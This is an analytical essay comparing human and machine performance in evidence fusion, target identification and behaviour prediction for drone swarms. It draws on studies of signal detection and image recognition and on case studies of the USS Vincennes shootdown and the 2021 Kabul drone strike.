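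People do less well than machines when the evidence consists of facts and scores. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies that compared expert judgement with fixed procedures, such as equations, for combining data about human health and behaviour. The fixed procedures were about 10 percent more accurate on average, but they did substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

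Grove and the psychologist Paul Meehl had earlier made a stronger claim in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They drew on 136 studies and concluded that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the informal one. Both works are about patients and other people, not drones, so they do not show by how much software would outperform a swarm operator. But they make it hard to argue that people have a general talent for combining evidence.

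The comparison uses a given set of data, however, and an expert may know something outside it. Meehl himself gave the standard example decades earlier. A formula might predict quite accurately that a certain professor will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula.

### Knowledge from outside the swarm

The sister's knowledge of the hut is out-of-band information of the same kind as the broken leg. But having such information is different from combining it well. Suppose the operator hears from the sister and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the hiker is near the hut, and a 20 percent chance that the hiker is by the stream. The drones search around the hut and find nobody. If they would have found the hiker there nine times out of ten, the chance that the hiker is near the hut is now

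(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29

After one unsuccessful search of the hut, most of the drones should move to the stream. An operator who remembers how confident the sister sounded may send them round the hut again. The operator would probably do better to enter the 80 percent and let the software do the calculation, if it has a field for that figure.

People can also double-count. If the helicopter crew, a police officer and the team leader all tell the operator that the hiker was heading for the hut, the operator may treat these as three independent reports, even though all three people may have heard it from the sister. A drone's message can include a record of its source, but people rarely say who told them something, and they don't state their uncertainty as a variance.

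The other argument for people is that they notice when a source is broken, out of date or deceptive. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, came close to testing this. Its 33 participants watched simulated video from a driverless ground vehicle, with an inset view from a drone flying about ten seconds ahead. The vehicle stopped at places where a truck or a pile of logs might block the way. In one of the two missions, it then prompted the participant to let it continue or take manual control.

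In some trials the drone's and the vehicle's pictures both showed a clear path. In others the drone's picture showed an obstacle but the vehicle's did not. The path was clear in all the trials that Andersson and Othman analysed, so nobody needed to take over. Participants took over in 10 of the 132 trials where the pictures agreed (7.6 percent) and 42 of the 132 where they conflicted (31.8 percent). Each participant made four decisions of each kind.

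The participants noticed the conflict, and their average rating of the system's reliability in these trials fell from 6.4 to 2.9 on a scale of 1 to 7. Most also weighed the sources sensibly. The drone's picture was older, and they let the vehicle continue about two-thirds of the time. But not all of them understood the conflict. Several were unsure when the drone had taken its picture, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle, although the experimenters had explained that it flew ahead. The thesis recommends displaying the time difference on the screen.

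A rule of believing the newer picture would have made no mistakes in these trials, but this is weak evidence for the rule because the vehicle's own camera was never the faulty source. The experiment did not compare participants with fusion software. Taking over may also have been reasonable caution, because the vehicle had already stopped and the scenario ended before anyone had to drive. Most videos also contained an unplanned still image from the drone a few seconds before the request, which gave participants extra time and drew their attention to the drone. The participants were a convenience sample with an average age of 28.

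Even so, the result affects whether an operator saves more missions than they ruin. In the earlier calculation, an operator who wrongly intervened in 5 percent of sound missions broke even when the swarm went wrong in about 5 percent of missions. If the operator wrongly intervened in 31.8 percent, with everything else unchanged, the break-even point would rise to about 25 percent. Most real interventions in response to conflicting data would probably do less damage than the calculation assumes, but an operator who cannot tell which source is wrong may intervene often.

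### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the world's most advanced air-defence system. Because the system's recordings survived, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare what the system had measured with what the crew believed, almost second by second.

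The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used as a military base, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. It flew inside its assigned corridor, transmitted a civilian identification code and climbed steadily. The ship's radar system recorded all of this correctly. The crew fired on the aircraft seven minutes after first detecting it, believing it was an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

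The first mistake was linking a military identification signal to the airliner. An operator picked up the signal early in the flight, and it was a kind the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The equipment received signals from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand to follow an aircraft. The investigators thought it might still have been set to the airfield, and that the signal came from a military aircraft there. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day had extended the equipment's range. The ship's main system never attached the military signal to the airliner, but the operator announced a possible F-14 to the whole team, and somebody put the label on the large display in front of the captain.

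Later reports seemed to fit the label. In the last minute or so, another operator repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although that operator's own console would have shown it climbing past 12,000 feet. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the altitude on the console in front of them. The adviser later testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues the adviser had found reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress rejects information that does not fit what they expect.

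Three other members of the crew supported the report of a descent. In a review attached to the inquiry, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was not clear that they had reached that conclusion independently. This is double counting by people. The four reports, made on the same circuit, seemed to be separate measurements, but some may only have repeated the first.

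The crew also had out-of-band information that might have saved the airliner, a timetable of civilian flights that listed Flight 655. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, a sailor checked the timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the airliner was 27 minutes late. One officer told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the remark.

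Suspicion of deception made the evidence harder to use. Crowe argued that an attacker might have transmitted a civilian code, or flown in a civilian corridor, as camouflage. That was possible, and people are supposed to be good at considering such possibilities. But by that reasoning, nearly every sign that the aircraft was an airliner could also be a sign that it was a fighter in disguise, which left little evidence that could change the crew's minds.

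The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if the combat system had been his only source of information. This is the strongest official support for the view that people made the system's information less accurate. The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the region, thought it may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, given how little time was left and how many other signs suggested an attack. The captain had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes and was directing a gun battle throughout.

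Aegis also did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Its radar operators could not tell the size of a contact, and Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. The system merged measurements well, but the crew had to interpret them. The large screens did not help, because they could not show altitude in real time.

The machine may even have caused part of the confusion. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474, but the ships' linked systems then gave it the number 4131. According to Cox, the captain asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the aircraft that now had that number, a US Navy jet approaching its carrier. The inquiry could not explain the reports of a descent, but its timeline fits part of this account. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator briefly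 selected track 4474, which was then 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots.

A crew with simpler equipment integrated the same evidence correctly. The frigate *Sides* was nearby, and its captain, David Carlson, had also heard the contact called an F-14. He saw that it was climbing and emitting no fighter radar signals. According to Cox, Carlson then had the ship's missile radar pointed at it, which a fighter pilot would probably have noticed and reacted to. The aircraft did not react, and Carlson judged it to be an airliner. He did not tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that a ship with Aegis would have better information.

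## Whether people or machines identify targets better

Suppose a drone searching for a missing hiker picks up something warm under a tree. *Detection* is deciding that something is there. *Classification* is deciding what kind of thing it is, such as a person or a deer. *Identification* is deciding which one it is, such as the missing hiker or a birdwatcher. The last task is judging *status*, such as whether the person needs help or, in a war, whether the person is a soldier or a civilian.

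Software can already do the first three jobs in some settings. The review *Animal Welfare Implications of Digital Tools for Monitoring and Management* describes a program that finds koalas in thermal drone images and tells them apart from people and kangaroos. Another program found and individually identified up to 98 percent of the cows in a herd of 23 by their coats.

Status is harder to identify because it depends on conduct and context as well as appearance. A hiker sunbathing on a rock may look the same from above as one lying there with a broken ankle. It helps to know whether the person has moved in the past hour or failed to turn up at a hut. Conduct can also mislead, since someone walking briskly along a path may need rescuing. Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020), in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems), describe lost children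 who hide because they fear punishment, and people with dementia who set off for places they knew when they were young.

In war, people may also disguise their status. In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, written for a NATO research group, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) point out that some fighters mix with civilians and avoid recognisable military vehicles. They conclude that a person must make the final decision to attack. But they ran no test, and identifying these fighters, which is very difficult for a machine, may be very difficult for a person too.

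Researchers have mostly compared people and machines at detecting and classifying targets, with mixed results. These results provide little evidence about whether people or machines better judge a target's status, the job Draper and colleagues most want a person to do.

### Ability and willingness to say yes

*Signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly from work on radar, distinguishes between how well an observer can tell targets from other objects and how readily the observer reports a target. An observer who flags every warm shape in a valley will flag a hiker there, even without being able to tell a hiker from other warm objects.

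In the theory, each object gives the observer an impression of a certain strength. Targets give stronger impressions on average, but a warm rock may seem more like a person than a person half under a bush does. The observer reports a target when the impression is stronger than a threshold. With a lower threshold, the observer finds more people but also mistakes more rocks for people.

Let H be the *sensitivity*, the share of real targets that the observer flags, and F the *false-alarm rate*, the share of other objects that the observer flags. If the impressions from targets and from other objects follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two curves is

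d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. A higher d′ means a greater ability to discriminate. A separate number describes the threshold:

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

It is positive for an observer who is reluctant to say yes and negative for one who is eager. Here are three imaginary operators and a machine:

| Observer | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
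|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant operator | 70% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Balanced operator | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Eager operator | 99% | 41% | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Machine | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 |

The three operators are equally good at telling people from rocks. The machine is better than all of them, but anyone who compared only sensitivity would choose the eager operator.

The best threshold for identifying something as a target depends on the harm each kind of mistake could do. In a rescue, missing the hiker may be fatal, while checking a rock takes a few minutes, so it makes sense to set a low threshold. But before a weapon release, a false alarm could kill somebody.

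Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even less informative when targets are rare. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles are targets, the machine in the table classifies 95 percent of the vehicles correctly, while a machine that never flags anything classifies 99 percent correctly.

Engineers who work with images usually report *recall*, another word for sensitivity, and *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. A false-alarm rate is hard to define for a photograph of a hillside, because nobody can count the things in it that are not people. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), which tests software that spots drones in heat images, reports the share of targets missed and the share of flags that are wrong. The second figure depends on how common the targets are, so it can change between missions even if the software and its threshold stay the same.

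Recall and precision together may not settle which system is better. Gotovac and colleagues had earlier tested several programs on photographs of people in wild country. One program had a recall of 85.0 percent and a precision of 58.1 percent, and another had a recall of 88.9 percent and a precision of 34.8 percent. For every 100 people in the pictures, the second program finds about four more but raises about 105 more false alarms, so it is better only if someone has time to check the extra alarms.

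### Distorted photographs

In 2018 people were clearly better than neural networks at recognising objects in degraded pictures. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed people photographs for a fifth of a second, asked them to choose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle, and gave three leading neural networks the same task. The study covered twelve kinds of distortion and almost 83,000 human trials. The networks did about as well as people when only the colours changed, but people did better on nearly everything else, including blur, rotation and random noise. When the noise was strong, one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

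The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. These networks beat people on the distortions they had trained on, but failed badly on others. One network that had learned to recognize pictures with scattered black and white dots did no better than guessing when the noise was a more even grain, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tuned for and the conditions it operates in. Many people still have results like these in mind when they say human vision is more robust.

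Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that models trained on huge collections of web pictures have probably seen blur and noise many times, so blur and noise no longer test how well a model handles unfamiliar distortions. They invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small, unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 models and 19 people. The people saw each picture for up to 2.5 seconds and made 11,400 judgements in total.

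The best models did far better than the best people on three of the distortions (stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares) and about as well on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest version of one of them. This comparison slightly favours the models because it takes the best of 58 for each distortion, whereas a rescue team has to choose its software before it knows the weather. However, the named chatbots in the test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and current models may do better.

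Distribution shift was still a problem. One large model scored 99.8 percent on clean pictures but 24.6 percent on pictures with stickers. Training it on the same distortions raised its score on the stickered pictures to 67.4 percent, so those pictures contained a lot of usable information that the model had not been using.

All of these pictures showed an ordinary object, and the observer knew that one of 16 answers was correct. By contrast, a swarm's cameras mostly record ground with nobody on it.

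### Searching from the air

Gotovac and colleagues ran a more realistic test with Croatia's mountain rescue service. They hid people in rocky country, dressed and posed like typical missing persons, and had drones photograph the area from 50 metres up. Rescue experts examined both the raw photographs and copies on which an algorithm had marked possible people. The algorithm found a larger share of the people than the experts did. The experts were more accurate with the marked copies than with the raw photographs.

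Other comparisons have mixed results. In *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones*, people who searched thermal and colour images did statistically better than software, but the software was much faster. The koala-finding program was more accurate than people who analysed the images by hand. In *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of large mammals*, a survey of caribou, the software sometimes did better than inexperienced observers, some of whom mistook many adults for calves. Both struggled with the hardest of the three categories. The researchers checked the software's answers against an experienced observer's, so their test could not show whether the software was better than that observer.

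The difference in speed is much clearer. In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) asked people online to find a person in each of about 5,000 drone photographs. At a height of 30 metres, each photograph covered 2,500 square metres. People needed about 18 seconds to search one, while software could take less than a tenth of a second. At those rates, searching one square kilometre would take a person two hours and a computer under 40 seconds. If thirty drones each moved on to new ground every 18 seconds, it would take thirty people to keep up.

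Both the participants and the software the researchers tested did worse as the camera moved further away and as branches or rocks hid more of the person. The software performed very poorly beyond 10 metres when less than half of the person was visible. The participants knew that every picture contained a person, so the experiment could not measure how often they would have reported seeing someone who wasn't there.

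Fatigue is likely to make people perform worse on a real mission. A search in Croatia can produce more than 2,000 photographs a day, and Gotovac and colleagues report that each takes a person 5 to 45 seconds to examine, so 2,000 would take about 3 to 25 hours. They note that a person's attention declines over time, while an algorithm's performance does not. But they expect an experienced searcher to do better than the software in unfamiliar surroundings that it wasn't trained on.

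*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, reports that two widely used software detectors lost 30 and 50 percent of their performance when researchers moved them from ground-level to aerial images. A person photographed from high up may cover only a few pixels.

*AegisBench* (2026) tests three kinds of person detector in the conditions that rescue drones meet. In low light, all three found nobody in either set of pictures, and their results on real night photographs were similar. Changing the detection threshold made no difference. In signal detection theory, this means the detectors had lost the ability to tell people from the background, rather than being set too cautiously. An operator would struggle to notice this failure, because a frame in which the software has missed someone looks exactly like a frame of empty ground.

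Thermal cameras can help at night, though Gotovac and colleagues consider them unsuitable for the hot Mediterranean summers, when most of their searches take place. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes a method that combines thermal images from along a drone's flight path so that the leaves in front of a person fade out. A swarm could presumably collect such images from many angles at once. The machine's advantage here comes mainly from combining images, since a person looking at one frame cannot see through the leaves.

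The same paper describes a test by two researchers, Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy, who ran two such programs on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. Neither produced a useful lead. One, which had done well on the Croatian photographs, missed members of the search party and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. In another case, programs that look for anything unusual were tested on police footage of a forest from about 300 metres up. Their precision was below 3.5 percent, or more than 27 false alarms for each correct flag.

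These failures do not show that people would have found more in the same footage. Croatian rescuers who examined drone photographs by eye have also failed. A ten-day search for a missing man on Biokovo mountain in 2020 involved more than 340 people and six drones but did not find him.

### Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage makes targets look more like their background, so observers miss more of them. It can be accidental. Gotovac and colleagues note that lost children often wear green or brown, and that hunters who need rescuing have usually dressed to avoid being seen.

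*Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) describes a system that combines a vision model with readings of people's brain activity as they look at pictures. People also had trouble seeing the camouflaged objects that the model missed, but when it flagged something in an empty scene, they could easily tell that nothing was there. The researchers observed this in the model's failed cases and did not test it in a controlled comparison. If it holds for drones, operators will be much better at rejecting a swarm's false alarms than at finding what it has missed.

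Decoys are made to look like targets, so identifying a target also requires judging whether it is real. Draper and colleagues hope that experienced people can see through new deceptions, but qualify this with "if possible". An operator may know that a unit has used inflatable vehicles before, or notice that a supposed truck has left no tracks. But decoy makers have usually designed for human eyes, so a decoy may fool the operator as well as the software.

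### Rare targets and second opinions

The usual proposal is for the machine to search for targets and a person to check what it finds. Whether this works depends mostly on how rare the targets are and how independently the person judges the machine's findings.

Take the 1,000 vehicles again, of which 10 are the ones sought. The machine has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On average it flags

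10 × 0.95 = 9.5 sought vehicles

990 × 0.05 = 49.5 other vehicles

Only 9.5 of the machine's 59 flags are correct, or about 16 percent. The share is this low, even though the machine performs well, because non-targets outnumber targets 99 to 1.

Suppose a person then checks each flag and approves 90 percent of the real targets and 10 percent of the false alarms, regardless of why the machine flagged them. The approved flags would include 8.55 real targets and 4.95 false alarms, so about 63 percent would be right. The person would also reject about one real target.

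But the vehicles the machine flagged may also look suspicious to the person, or the person may simply trust the machine. If the person accepts 80 percent of the machine's false alarms, 39.6 remain alongside the 8.55 real targets. Only about 18 percent of the approved flags are then correct, barely more than with no check, and the check has still lost a real target.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Each check multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a target by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. The starting odds are 10 to 990. The machine multiplies them by 19 (0.95/0.05), and an independent person multiplies them by another 9 (0.9/0.1). A person who accepts most of the machine's mistakes multiplies them by only 1.125 (0.9/0.8).

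Adding 50 decoys that the machine flags as readily as real targets would lower the share of its flags that are correct from 16 percent to about 9 percent. An independent check by a person would raise that share to about 47 percent if the person rejects nine decoys out of ten, but only to about 15 percent if the person accepts nine out of ten.

Nobody has measured that 80 percent for swarm operators, but a study of face recognition offers some evidence on how independent human checkers are. Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave 801 people pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched. The reviewers caught some of the mistakes, but they did worse when the software used a stricter threshold, probably because a strict threshold already removes the easy mistakes and leaves pairs of strangers who look very alike to anyone. How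 much the reviewers helped also depended on which company's algorithm had made the mistake.

A person is more useful for checking a machine if the two make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how often people and models got the same pictures wrong, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means exactly the same pictures. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.4, which is encouraging for teams of people and machines. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) finds that models trained on both pictures and language agree most consistently with people across easy and hard distortions. If such models replace older detectors on drones, the machines may become easier to understand, but a person who checks them may catch fewer of their mistakes.

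The person in this example sees only the 59 flags, so they cannot find the targets the machine misses (0.5 on average). With the low-light failure described in *AegisBench*, the person would have no flags to check.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, had worked for an American aid group for many years. People watched the car for eight hours and made the decision to strike.

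Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 other people. According to U.S. Central Command (2021), the team responsible for the strike received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some contradictory, about further attacks in the 36 hours before it. A white Corolla came up repeatedly. At 8:52 a.m., Ahmadi's car stopped at a compound that the military had linked to the Islamic State group and was watching with as many as six drones.

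From then on, analysts interpreted what they saw to fit that suspicion. The innocent explanations come partly from the military's later review and partly from a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished.

| What the team observed | How they understood it | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped at the watched compound, and its passengers collected a bag | Contact with the Islamic State group | Ahmadi was picking up his employer's laptop |
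| Men unloaded jugs at a second compound | A possible link to a report of a militant leader delivering supplies | The compound was the aid group's headquarters |
| Men loaded containers into the boot | Explosives | Water |
| A large fireball followed the missile | Explosives in the car | A propane tank behind the car |

The first row is still disputed. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, maintained that militants had used the compound and that someone fired rockets from it the next day. The newspaper's evidence suggested that the compound was the home of Ahmadi's boss, who denied any link with the group. A senior official said analysts were considering whether the real safe house was next door.

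All day, the cameras followed the car that the analysts had chosen. The analysts' main mistake was to take a civilian car for a military target. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; CIVCAS means civilian casualties) found "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", but no violation of law. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

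Some invented figures show how much damage this can do. Suppose the car's colour and its first stop justified a 10 percent suspicion that it carried a bomb. The team then makes five separate observations, such as passengers getting in or men loading containers. Aid workers do these things too, so suppose an attacker is only 1.2 times as likely as an aid worker to do each one. The five observations together raise the probability to about 22 percent. If the analysts assume an attacker is three times as likely to do each one, it rises to about 96 percent. They then become more certain the longer they watch, even though they learn little.

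The team also failed to notice a child. The car entered the courtyard at 4:51 p.m. and the missile struck at 4:53. The team believed that only two adults were present, but the inspector general's review of the video found a child visible two minutes before the launch, CBS News reported. Software that marks people in video might have detected the child, though the footage was grainy and no published test shows that it would.

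McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that the team had no time to study the driver's habits over several days. Both statements may be true, since the analysts had eight hours to decide what the car was doing but about two minutes to find out who was near it when it stopped.

The ground commander at the airport, Major General Christopher Donahue, also checked the decision and agreed to the strike after asking several questions. But he was probably relying on the same team's account of what the car had been doing. If so, he was more like the checker who accepts 80 percent of a machine's mistakes than the independent one.

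The military was slow to correct its mistake even after new evidence arrived. Military analysts reported within minutes that civilians might have died, and within three hours concluded that the strike had killed at least three children, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties that day, but its leaders kept defending the strike. Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021) describes how investigations by the New York Times and the Washington Post challenged the official account about a week before McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September. Many of the details became public only in January 2023, when the military released 66 partly blacked-out pages after a lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

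The inspector general recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations, and a review of how teams check for civilians. A computer given the same intelligence and assumptions might have made the same mistake about Ahmadi. The commanders did not know that the second compound belonged to an aid group, and the drone images did not show it.

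## Whether people or machines predict human actions better

The Kabul strike depended on predicting what the driver would do as well as identifying a target, because the analysts believed that the driver was about to attack. Researchers seldom test such predictions. They more often measure how well people or software predict what someone will do in the next few seconds, which is a different skill.

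A swarm operator may need to make four kinds of prediction, each with its own way of keeping score:

| Kind of prediction | Example | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Where will the hiker be in five seconds? | Distance between the predicted and actual positions |
| Intention | Does the hiker mean to cross the stream? | Precision, recall and F1 |
| Choice | Will the hiker take the path to the hut or the road? | Probability given to the path the hiker took |
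| Response to being watched | Will the hiker wave at a drone or hide from it? | Results over repeated encounters |

*F1* combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

A pedestrian may want to cross a road but wait for a car to pass, so *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) presents a model that predicts both the intention and the action. It also warns against relying only on accuracy, precision and F1, because a method may score well on them even if it cannot tell apart the two groups of pedestrians it is meant to distinguish. *Intention Recognition of Pedestrians and Cyclists by 2D Pose Estimation* (2019) measures how long before the event a program recognises that someone will cross. For a person standing still, the event begins in the first frame in which a leg moves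 forward.

### The next few seconds

People do better than general-purpose AI models at predicting from close-up video whether a pedestrian will cross the road. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) used 115 two-second dashboard-camera clips filmed at night in six cities. Each clip stopped when a marked pedestrian either started to cross or did not. Five licensed drivers were right 88 percent of the time on average, compared with 79 percent for ChatGPT 5.5 and 60 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

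Only 32 of the clips led to a crossing, so always answering "no" would have been right 72 percent of the time, more often than Gemini was. The F1 scores separate the three more clearly, at 0.80 for the people, 0.64 for ChatGPT and 0.43 for Gemini. ChatGPT got all 20 clips from Tokyo right, while the people averaged 87 percent there, but 20 clips are too few to show that it predicts crossings in Tokyo better than people do.

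Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (2026), in *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*, found a similar gap with a stationary robot that holds a tray. Five people and six AI models that can interpret images had to predict whether a marked person would take something from the tray or put something on it within two seconds. The person did so in 25 of the 100 recordings. The people watched marked video and had an average F1 of 0.77. The best model score was 0.57, from a single close-up picture, and no model scored above 0.51 on the video that the people saw. The models often considered only whether the person was approaching, while people also used cues such as gaze and whether someone's hands were full.

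The human advantage shrank when the judges could see less. Four people who saw only a moving stick figure, drawn over a still picture of the scene, had an average F1 of 0.57. The best of three small programs trained on such figures scored 0.49. Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.40. A drone's camera may show even less than a stick figure.

However, people can sometimes interpret sparse movement well. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) uses films in which a few moving dots represent human bodies. Two people identified social interactions correctly about 96.5 percent of the time. The models scored between 28 and 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Two people are a tiny sample, and dots that mark a whole body show its movements more clearly than a view from directly overhead, which hides most of the legs.

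The judges in the tray experiment took an average of 4.4 seconds per recording to answer a question about the next two seconds, so their answers would usually have come too late for a working robot. The large models took between 2.5 and 17 seconds. The small programs took at most 17 milliseconds, not counting the time to find the person's joints in the image. A mediocre prediction that arrives in time is more useful than a good but late one for keeping a drone clear of someone who is about to step sideways.

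Neither experiment asked people to predict a path in metres. An operator could hardly do that several times a second for everyone below thirty drones, so software would have to predict paths in any case. Specialised software also predicts crossings better than the chatbots' scores might suggest. Takken and You cite one program with accuracies of 89 and 93 percent on two standard sets of videos, filmed mostly in daylight. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.89 for crossings on one set of videos and 0.78 on a harder one. But no people judged the same clips in these tests, so the programs' scores cannot be compared directly with human performance.

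### Centaur and the prediction of choices

A forecast of a choice is more useful with a probability attached. Researchers often score such forecasts by *negative log-likelihood*, which is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability that the predictor gave to the option the person actually chose. Lower is better. If the hiker takes the hut path, a predictor that gave it a probability of 80 percent scores 0.22, while one that gave it 1 percent scores 4.6. Confident mistakes are therefore very costly. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69.

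Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used this measure to test Centaur, a model designed to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They built it by further training Llama, an existing language model, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Most of the experiments involved simple tasks, such as choosing between slot machines or remembering letters. They held back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

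Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to what these new people chose, while specialised psychological models assigned about 57 percent (scores of 0.44 and 0.56, where lower is better). Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had a specialised model for comparison. It had trained on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still beat the specialised model when the same game involved magic carpets instead.

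These results show that Centaur can predict choices better than other machines, but not better than people can, because nobody asked people to predict the same choices.

The debate since then has mostly been about what Centaur learned. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting someone's next choice from producing realistic behaviour unaided. They simulated a game in which one slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, until the odds swap halfway through. A program that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice does quite well, because people usually repeat their choices. But if the program plays alone, it keeps choosing the same machine after the odds change. When Centaur played alone, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs never switched. It also did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting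 test outside its training data.

This weakness would matter in a search. A program that predicts the hiker will keep doing the same thing will usually be right, but it will be wrong when the hiker changes plan, which is when the searchers most need a prediction.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tests whether Centaur uses the instructions that participants received. Liu and Ding took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even when given only the sequence of keys people had pressed. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns in the data. But it predicted better with the original text, so it did not ignore the text completely.

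Other critics objected that Centaur does not think like a person. According to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that it could recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. These differences matter more to psychologists than to a rescue team, which needs accurate predictions rather than a realistic memory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes a more practical limitation, which is that Centaur lacks visual and spatial abilities and so could not watch a drone's video.

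In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies left out of the training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur in place of volunteers to develop theories, then tested them on ten experiments with real people.

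### Predicting who will reoffend

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) is a well-known comparison of how well people and software predict what individuals will do. It examined COMPAS, commercial software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Four hundred people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A simple formula using two pieces of information did almost as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

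People's apparently good result depended on the conditions. The descriptions contained only five facts, all useful, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. They then changed the conditions, using 645 participants in all.

In the original data, the police had rearrested 48 percent of the defendants. When Lin and colleagues asked about violent crime, for which 11 percent were rearrested, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. People were right 83 percent of the time with feedback and 60 percent without it. People overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how low it was. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been right 89 percent of the time, so COMPAS's accuracy here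 is not impressive.

A fairer test is to rank defendants by risk. In one group, about 9 percent later returned to prison. People who read descriptions with ten extra facts put 58 percent of these reoffenders in the riskier half of their rankings, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The figure was 74 percent for an existing checklist and 80 percent for the researchers' own statistical model. The extra facts improved the model's rankings but hardly changed people's.

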